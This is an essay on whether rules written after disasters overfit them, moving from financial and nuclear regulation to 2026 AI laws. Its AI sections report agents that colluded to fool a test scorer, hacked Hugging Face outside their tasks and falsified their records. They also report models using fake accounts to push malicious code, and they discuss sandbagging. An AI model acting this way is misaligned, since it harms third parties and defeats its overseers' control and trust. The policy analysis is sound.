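Crans-Montana banned indoor sparklers within a week of its fire. England had still not updated its fire guidance nearly eight years after the deaths at Lakanal House. Critics of reactive rules want lawmakers to wait until they know what happened. Defenders answer that lawmakers who wait usually do nothing. Legal scholars have debated this question most thoroughly in relation to financial crises.

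### Romano's case against crisis laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, sets out the case against writing rules after a disaster in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014). Legislators who want to keep their seats have to act during a crisis, because voters and journalists blame them for delay. But nobody yet understands what caused the crisis, so legislators adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared, often for a different problem. The resulting law is then very hard to repeal. If all of this is right, crisis laws will contain many long-lasting mistakes.

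Congress does seem to feel pressure to act after a crisis. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, examined 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten of them passed during one of three banking crises or within two years afterwards. Those periods cover 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed these laws about twice as often during them as at other times.

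Congress also acts before it knows the causes of a disaster. It set up a commission to explain the 2008 financial crisis, but passed the Dodd-Frank Act six months before the commission reported.

Romano's main example of borrowed proposals is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act requires auditors to check a company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Congress copied this requirement from a 1991 law for banks without analysing whether it suited companies of every size, and complying proved very expensive for small ones.

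Nobody can fit a proposal to a disaster that hasn't happened yet, so an old proposal is more likely to be irrelevant than overfitted. But some old proposals are exactly what is needed. Investigators had wanted sprinklers in schools for fifty years before the fire at Our Lady of the Angels persuaded Chicago to require them.

As evidence that crisis laws persist, Romano points out that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley audits. Crisis laws also contain more restrictions to undo. She counted words such as "shall" and "prohibited" and found an average of 1,220 in the crisis laws and 339 in the others. Words like "if" and "unless", which make a law more complicated, were almost three times as common in the crisis laws. She adds that more regulation is not necessarily bad, since financial crises do enormous damage and a rule that prevents one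 may be worth its cost.

### Coffee's reply

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks reform has to happen in a crisis or it won't happen at all. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he relies on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, well-organised groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. A bank can gain a great deal from weakening a rule, while each of its depositors has very little to lose. A crisis makes the public angry enough to win for a while. When the anger fades, the industry regains its advantage, and regulators and legislators gradually weaken the law. Coffee calls this cycle the Regulatory Sine Curve.

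Limits on bankers' bonuses are a good example of a reform that stalled. Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrict pay that encouraged dangerous risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and new ones in 2016, but had adopted neither when Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, described the project as quietly abandoned.

Coffee admits that rushed laws can go too far. He thinks Dodd-Frank's original $50 billion threshold for strict supervision was probably too low, but that the $250 billion threshold Congress chose in 2018 might be too high. He warned that the new threshold would have exempted a lender the size of Countrywide, the mortgage company at the centre of the 2008 crisis. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was also below it.

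Coffee sees the relaxation of Sarbanes-Oxley's audit rule as evidence that legislators and regulators fix bad provisions fairly soon. Romano replies that the fix was small, took eight years and needed an act of Congress.

They also disagree about whether regulation rises and falls or only rises. Romano counted the restrictive words in federal banking regulations from 1915 to 2015 and found a steady climb with a few short dips. The deepest dip, in the late 1990s, was reversed within three years of its low point. This is evidence against Coffee's curve, but the rules could well be getting longer and weaker at the same time, which word counts can miss. For example, raising the threshold in 2018, after Romano's count ends, freed about two dozen banks from the strictest requirements but hardly changed the length of the law.

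Coffee's claim that only a crisis produces reform is too strong as a general rule. Fifteen of Romano's 25 banking laws came in ordinary times, although some of those loosened regulation. Outside finance, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues cite the American Acid Rain Program of 1990 in *Recalibrating risk* (2017) as a reform that did not follow a crisis.

### Expiry dates

Romano would make crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress passes them again. By then people should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law has done. She wants the original law to state the criteria for judging it, such as whether banks have become safer and whether small businesses pay more for loans. A panel of independent experts would recommend keeping, changing or dropping the law, and its recommendation would go to a vote automatically if the committees did nothing. In *Sunsetting as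 an adaptive strategy* (2021), Romano and the ecologist Levin defend expiry dates as a way of adapting to markets that keep changing.

Coffee objects that the industry would control the review. Romano answers that labour unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby on these questions too, and that businesses often disagree with each other. She adds that if, as Coffee believes, the industry already dominates the agencies that write the detailed rules, he should welcome a public review in Congress, which is harder to dominate.

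That is a fair answer about who would speak at the hearings, but an expiry date also means that a law lapses if Congress deadlocks, when it would otherwise stay in force. A six-year limit on Dodd-Frank would have run out in July 2016, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and a Democrat was president. Opponents could have ended the whole Act by refusing to hold a renewal vote. Romano's automatic vote would make that harder to do quietly, but both houses would still have to approve the renewal.

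The record of expiry dates is mixed. In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed laws under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. The reviews led states to close some minor agencies and improve others, but no major agency closed. Many states later stopped the reviews because they took so much time and money, though more than 20 still hold them. Congress gave the federal regulator of futures trading an expiry date in 1974 and has kept renewing the agency. Romano concedes that research on these reviews is limited and mostly qualitative. Because the reviews assess agencies, they are also only indirect evidence about safety rules.

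A planned review that leaves the rule in force avoids the problem of deadlock. The European ferry directive has one, due by 2033. Such a review can't force anyone to act on its findings, but it would have helped in some earlier cases. A review of California's furniture test after six years would have taken place in 1981, four years after the federal government banned Tris from children's clothing.

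### What happens after other kinds of crisis

In the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, a book that compares how the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, Balleisen and colleagues found that the responses varied widely. Some crises, such as Hurricane Katrina and perhaps America's mass shootings, have led to little new regulation. The book's cases don't show how often that happens, because the editors chose crises that were followed by some regulatory change.

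*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), an earlier work by one of the editors, finds that real reform, rather than cosmetic change, is more likely if the government had already worked on proposals that opponents blocked, if people feel the disaster could have happened to them, and if several disasters occur in a row. A series of disasters also gives rule-makers time to refine their ideas, as the seven fires did for the NFPA's committee. Balleisen notes that the process often takes a decade or more. Dodd-Frank called for 400 further rules, and regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. Even if legislators have to rush, the regulators who write the details usually have time to correct them.

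Studies in other settings differ on whether people learn more from failure than from success. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, found that organisations that launch rockets improved more after failed launches than after successful ones, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. A 2013 study of 71 heart surgeons learning a new operation, by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino, found that the surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but did learn from their colleagues' failures. One explanation is that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck.

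These findings mildly favour learning from disasters, since regulators mostly study other people's failures. But a launch team or a surgeon soon gets another chance to test the lesson, while a legislature may wait decades for a similar disaster, so it can believe a wrong lesson for much longer.

### Which cases people remember

Critics of reactive rules usually argue from selected cases and leave out the accidents that other rules prevented. Suppose governments write 1,000 safety rules, and 300 of them each prevent one disaster while 20 each cause one. The rules would have prevented 15 disasters for every one they caused, but a historian's list of cases would contain only the 20 failures.

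Another kind of selection makes reactive rules look better than they are. Imagine 100 identical road junctions, each averaging two crashes a year. By chance alone, about five will have five or more crashes in a given year. If the city puts cameras at those five, their crashes will probably fall by more than half the next year even if the cameras do nothing, because the bad year was mostly bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Lawmakers also act after unusually bad years, so the quiet years that follow are weak evidence that their rules worked.

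### Three Mile Island and the largest pipe

If rules written after accidents overfit them, regulators could instead work out in advance what might go wrong. American nuclear regulators did this when they had almost no accidents to learn from. They required designers to assume that the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor would break completely and instantly, with water pouring from both ends. They reasoned that a plant able to survive this could survive any smaller break.

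On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. (The lamps on the Estonia's bridge were misleading in a similar way.) As the pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank where the operators measured the water level. They concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. The valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped.

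President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It criticised the industry and its regulators for focusing too much on large breaks and assuming that smaller accidents needed little attention. A large break happens so fast that automatic equipment has to respond, but a small leak develops slowly, so the outcome depends on whether the operators understand it, and nobody had prepared them for this one.

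The large-break rule had provided plenty of equipment, and the commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. But the rule had drawn attention away from other kinds of accidents. A 1975 federal study had found that small leaks and ordinary breakdowns contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large breaks did. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that made both reactors wrote a warning, but it never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

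The preoccupation with large breaks continued after the accident. *UCS Causes Meltdowns at US Nuclear Reactors (no, really)* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes a flaw that inspectors found at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan in August 1997. After a pipe break, pumps first add stored water to the reactor and then recirculate the water that has collected in the basement. The plant's safety studies assumed that all of the spilled water would reach the pumps, but some of it would stay in two side spaces until it was more than 11 feet deep in one and 13 feet in the other. A large break would fill these spaces quickly. With a small or medium break, the stored water might run out first, leaving the pumps without enough water to cool the core. Workers fixed the problem by boring holes nearly ten feet lower in the wall.

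No reactor has ever had the accident the rule describes, a sudden and complete break of its largest pipes. In *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Weaver, Wagner and colleagues (2026) count no such break in more than 20,000 combined years of reactor operation. They estimate that protecting against one costs hundreds of millions of dollars per reactor over its lifetime, and recommend that regulators stop requiring plants to be designed for it.

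The operating record alone cannot justify leaving an event out of a reactor's design. After 20,000 reactor-years without the event, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,700 a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. The report cites one in 100,000 a year as a typical cut-off for events that designers need not consider. Showing a rate that low from experience would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an event.

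The better evidence comes from how these pipes fail. Their steel is ductile, so a crack grows slowly and leaks before the pipe breaks, and operators can detect the leak. Calculations based on this put the risk of a break from cracks far below the cut-off. Earthquakes are the more likely cause of a break, at up to one in a million reactor-years. Around 1981, Germany stopped using the full break to calculate forces on a plant's structures, with no documented loss of safety.

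The main reason for caution is that the argument for relaxing the large-break rule depends on good inspection. A steam-circuit pipe burst at a nuclear plant in Virginia in 1986, killing four people, and another burst in Japan in 2004, killing five. The walls of both pipes had worn thin unnoticed. These pipes were made of a different steel from reactor pipes, and neither carried water through the reactor. In France, inspectors began finding cracks in pipes connected to the reactor circuit in 2021, and the owner repaired them before any broke. Regulators who relax the rule should still require enough pumping capacity for leaks nobody has imagined. At Three Mile Island, the spare capacity would have been enough if the crew had used it.

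### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

A goal-based rule requires each operator to identify the dangers of its own plant, so the rule is not limited to one accident chosen in advance. Britain adopted this approach offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Workers had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift, unaware of this, started the pump, and gas leaked out and ignited. The platform's fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers from being sucked into the water intakes, which made everyone else less safe.

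Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, took two years and made 106 recommendations. The most important was that every operator should write a safety case for its platform, the kind of document England now requires for tall blocks of flats. A regulator would have to accept it before the platform could operate. The rules took effect in 1993 and covered existing platforms too.

This was a reactive rule that Cullen borrowed from the rules for chemical plants on land, so it fits Romano's description of old proposals revived by a disaster. But it wasn't rushed, and it was broader than a rule fitted to Piper Alpha's details, which would have covered loose plates on pumps.

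No fire or explosion on a British platform has killed nearly as many people since Piper Alpha in 1988. This is only modest evidence that safety cases work, because if such disasters happened once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 15% chance of none in the 38 years since. Helicopter crashes have caused the largest losses of life in that time, including 16 deaths in 2009.

The weakness of a safety case is that people can write one without thinking about safety. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only a year or two old. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who reviewed the accident for the government, reported in 2009 that the document was full of errors. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved and more than 30% unclassified.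 Because the Nimrod had flown for over 30 years, nearly everyone involved had assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by the people who operate the equipment instead of by outside contractors. Outsiders could also end up writing the safety cases for England's tall blocks, because a landlord can buy one from a consultant as easily as the Air Force did.

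### Testing a rule before adopting it

Formal Safety Assessment, the procedure that IMO introduced for ship rules after the Herald disaster, has five steps. Analysts list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, propose measures to reduce it, compare the measures' costs and benefits, and make recommendations. They often express the result as a cost per death prevented. If a device costs $500,000 per ship and prevents an average of 0.05 deaths over the ship's life, each prevented death costs $10 million. IMO's guidance has used a benchmark of about $3 million, which this device would exceed.

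The procedure has corrected at least one overfitted rule. After the Estonia sank, governments agreed that all large new passenger ships should have a helicopter landing area. An assessment found that the cost per life saved was far too high on ships other than ferries, and IMO dropped the requirement for those ships.

The test of cost per death prevented works less well when the numbers are uncertain. If the same device prevented 0.2 deaths instead of 0.05, the cost per death prevented would be $2.5 million and the device would pass. In 2002 IMO's safety committee supported making double sides compulsory on large new bulk carriers. Different assessments reached opposite conclusions, and in 2004 the committee made double sides optional. The estimates rely heavily on past accidents, as does the American airlines' ranking of safety measures.

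An assessment can also look for hazards that a new rule would create. Balleisen advises governments to consider the full range of possible measures after a crisis, and the risks each one adds. Dodd-Frank would have benefited from such an assessment. To make trades in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) safer, it moved many of them through central clearing. Romano reports that this increased the risk for pension funds because of how the clearing system handled their collateral.

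But a duty to test gives opponents something to challenge in court. In 2011 a business group persuaded a federal court to strike down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate directors, because the regulator had not analysed the rule's costs and benefits well enough. The rule had been in preparation for more than a decade. Romano uses the case to show that agencies can't analyse hundreds of rules on Congress's timetable, while Coffee uses it to show the power of a well-organised industry.

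Coffee also defends the Volcker Rule, which no such analysis of the 2008 crisis would have supported. The rule stops banks from betting on securities with what is effectively their depositors' money. Coffee concedes that such bets did not cause the crisis, but he does not think this matters much, because "all crashes come from the blind side". This is a reasonable argument for limiting risk broadly, but it could justify almost any restriction, so it needs some evidence that the restricted activity is dangerous.

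In the earlier cases, physical tests would have helped most, such as an inclining test of the Eastland and a laboratory test of Tris on bacteria. Such tests are cheaper than a full cost-benefit study and harder to dispute.

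## 2023 to 2026: AI rules that followed visible incidents

Lawmakers wrote some AI rules after a shock and others before any harm had occurred. The two kinds can be compared using an accident in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By then, Europe and California had written rules in response to a popular chatbot, teenage suicides and a wave of fake sexual images.

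### ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and putting strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants. A model that can screen applicants, write poems and debug software did not fit this scheme well. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the EU then "scrambled to modify its AI Act", according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

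EU governments were already discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, and the position they agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after it, had a section on the subject. But ChatGPT's success made the subject urgent and shaped the final law.

Companies that put general-purpose models on the European market must document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models, labeled as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027, another case of grandfathering.

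The duties are broad for a reactive rule, since they apply equally to chatbots and to models that programmers use. They do little about specialised models, however dangerous, or models that a company builds for itself and never releases.

### Companion chatbots

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. In January 2025, California legislators introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. While they were considering it, 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a lawsuit by the state of Florida that also mentions his death.

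SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The chatbots must also refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

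The reminders probably don't address what went wrong. The boy in Florida reportedly knew he was talking to software, and OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Raine to sources of help many times. The protocol is more useful because it covers everything the chatbot produces, including what comes after a referral.

The legislators defined a companion chatbot by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. This definition arguably covers ChatGPT, which OpenAI sold as a general assistant. A definition based on Character.AI's invented personalities would have left ChatGPT out, which would have been a more serious mistake.

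The law does less about other harms from long conversations. Florida's lawsuit alleges that the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University used ChatGPT, and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) mentions lawsuits over delusions. A suicide protocol would not necessarily help in either case. The SAFE KIDS Act, a federal bill of June 2026, also grew out of what one of its sponsors called "tragic stories" (Office of Sen. Curtis, 2026), but it aims more widely, at emotional dependence and the misuse of children's personal information.

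### The ban on "nudification" apps

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and the images spread quickly. The EU responded by amending the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

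Grok is a general chatbot, so a ban that reached only apps sold for undressing people would not cover the incident that prompted it. The ban's effect therefore depends largely on how regulators treat general tools with weak safeguards. The ban also leaves out fake voices used for fraud and fake videos of politicians. The Act requires people to label deepfakes, but fraudsters are unlikely to comply.

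A narrow ban is still reasonable here because the harm is specific and continuing, and hardly anybody loses a legitimate product. The same argument supports the sparkler ban at Crans-Montana.

But the amending law that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of them from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission's reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The EU thus acted within a year on a widely seen harm, while people whom software wrongly rejects for a job or loan have to wait longer for protection.

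### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and other software to carry out a task with little human direction. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the break-in. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI.

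On 8 July OpenAI began testing its models' hacking ability by launching tens of thousands of agents. To measure what the models could do, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat.

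About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised projects to fool the automatic scorer, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

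The first explanation of the motive soon changed. In July OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, but in August Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. A rule written in July might have told companies to keep answer keys off the internet, which would not have addressed the main motive.

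The August account may need correcting too. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they say these agents are often unreliable. Their data also left out some of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Several things had to go wrong together. The test included impossible tasks, agents that should have been isolated could communicate, OpenAI did not notice for days, and the models were willing to act outside their instructions. OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, which address the escape and the slow detection. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone won't prevent similar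 incidents as agents become more capable.

### How the earlier rules would have applied

California passed a law on disasters of roughly this kind before one happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first version, SB 1047, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state bills then moved away from liability and towards transparency. Newsom signed the milder SB 53 in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it.

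KQED reported in July that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, because SB 53 covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like this one. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

However, the state laws also count a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. SB 53 excludes such behaviour only in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had researched how to falsify their own records and had done so, on a small scale, in about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. The state would still have to show that this revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.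 So whether OpenAI had to report is debatable, and a reporting rule works poorly if a company can reasonably decide that it doesn't apply.

SB 53's drafters had based most of the definition on catastrophes they imagined, much as nuclear regulators planned for the largest pipe to break. What happened was smaller, and reporting it would have been very useful.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, anticipated the danger better. OpenAI signed the code, which is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. It names four risks that makers of the most powerful models must assess, including loss of control and cyberattacks. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype "not intended for release", so the Act's duties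 probably did not cover it. European regulators have a stronger argument that the Act covered the other model OpenAI named, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Thresholds based on computing power

Both laws use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶. If a chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the Californian one in about 116.

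The measure is available before anyone knows what a model can do, and it suited the years around 2020 to 2023, when developers improved their models mainly by training bigger ones on more data. Since then, developers have also improved results by letting a model work longer on each problem and by running many copies at once, neither of which adds to the training total. At Hugging Face, the agents together reached goals that none could have reached alone, and a threshold for a single model's training does not account for how many copies are cooperating.

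Training also becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year (an assumed rate), a model trained in 2027 with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could match one trained in 2025 with 10²⁶. The newer model would be well below California's threshold and just above Europe's.

Newsom had complained in his veto message that focusing on the largest models could create "a false sense of security", but the law he signed a year later kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The best defence of such thresholds is that they only decide who has to follow the rules, and a company like OpenAI is above any of them. Lawmakers can also combine or adjust them. The European Commission can change its figure or designate a smaller model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the first version of the federal FRONTIER Act added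 tests of revenue and spending.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws in its caption, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. Neither was written for AI, so neither could have been shaped by an AI accident. The state says OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and put people in danger by testing models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

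If the state proves this, it will have a strong case that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the complaint says, according to Xinhua, that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The Herald's owners also had near misses on record that they did not act on.

The state wants court orders to stop the practices, and it is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, but the orders would probably matter more than the money.

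Barmann reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters the suit seems to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The suit does target only one company, and in July KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Punishing a company for incidents it has admitted may lead others to disclose less. Wijk and colleagues worried that their own report could have the same effect and wrote that they took this into account. Aviation addressed this problem with NASA's confidential reporting scheme. But OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete even without a lawsuit, which is an argument for requiring reports.

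### Three bills in Congress

One of the federal bills, the FRONTIER Act, has origins that predate the break-in. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, but a discussion draft of its parent, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is dated 2 June, five weeks before the test began. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill came out of the earlier framework, though one co-sponsor mentioned the week's news. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces Washington's change of mood to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

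According to FPF, the June draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers. The first difference would have made the draft better than California's law at dealing with the break-in, and the second would have made it worse.

The other two bills came after the break-in, and their sponsors referred to events like it. In September, Senator Adam Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) described researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representative Sara Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). She and two colleagues published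 a draft of the SAFE AI Act about two weeks later.

By then Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills as they stood on 4 December, when none was law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

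| Bill | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

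The SAFE AI Act fits the break-in most closely. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the one against Hugging Face. It would also cover models that companies use only internally. The MONITOR Act's approval step would not have stopped a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Other parts of the SAFE AI Act go well beyond what the break-in called for. The regulator could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The power guards against AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can check them, which has not happened yet, but the incident gave its supporters a better chance of passing it.

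All three bills rely on evaluations, and the break-in happened during one. Testers may have to switch off a model's protections to find out how dangerous it is, as OpenAI did. Requiring more of these tests, at more organisations, could create a new hazard unless the rules also specify how testers must contain the models. Government evaluators inside the companies could insist on containment, which is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach. The government is already involving more people in safety checks, since a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

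The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. The delay would give regulators time to correct a mistaken first account of an accident, such as July's account of why the agents attacked. However, if the president signed the bill in March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028, more than two years after the break-in.

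## Would reactive AI standards fixate on the first visible failure?

Laws on AI usually leave the technical detail to standards, in which experts set out how to test a model or run an experiment safely. The argument that these standards will overfit has four premises: rules follow vivid events, the first vivid AI failures need not resemble the worst ones, AI changes faster than experts can write standards, and a fix aimed at a visible symptom can leave the cause in place or hide it. If all four hold, the first AI standards will work best against a failure that has already happened, and they may make the next one harder to notice.

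### Rules and vivid events

On 30 September 2026, twelve weeks after OpenAI began the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president testified that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Companies also reacted to that summer's incidents. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

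Many AI rules are reactive, but rule-makers had drafted some of the broadest before any of this. METR's January 2026 guide for laboratory staff covers California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, all of which predate the break-in by at least five months.

### First failures and worst failures

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that AI agents had affected real systems during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the internet.

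The UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its cyber test. In nine of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

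In all these tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. An obvious standard would require testers to cut such tests off from the internet, and AISI has already stopped allowing access by default. That standard would be worth having, but it would not help against a model that does harm during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers one such danger, "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse than it could across many tasks. Hugging Face noticed when an agent broke into its servers, but research that a model has deliberately done badly might go unnoticed.

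A good safety record can also be misleading. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still have about a 5% chance of surviving nine. But Challenger is a poor example of a disaster without evidence, because hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Engineers at the boosters' manufacturer argued against the launch the night before, but managers overruled them.

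Near misses often resemble the disaster that follows. The Eastland almost capsized in 1904, waves damaged the Diana II's bow visor before they tore off the Estonia's, and the same kind of valve stuck open at another reactor before Three Mile Island. The first AI failures could be just as useful as warnings if rule-makers focus more on the mechanism than the setting. At Hugging Face, the agents recognised that they were outside their assigned tasks and carried on. Agents that do this could cause harm in any job, whereas poor isolation matters mainly in tests.

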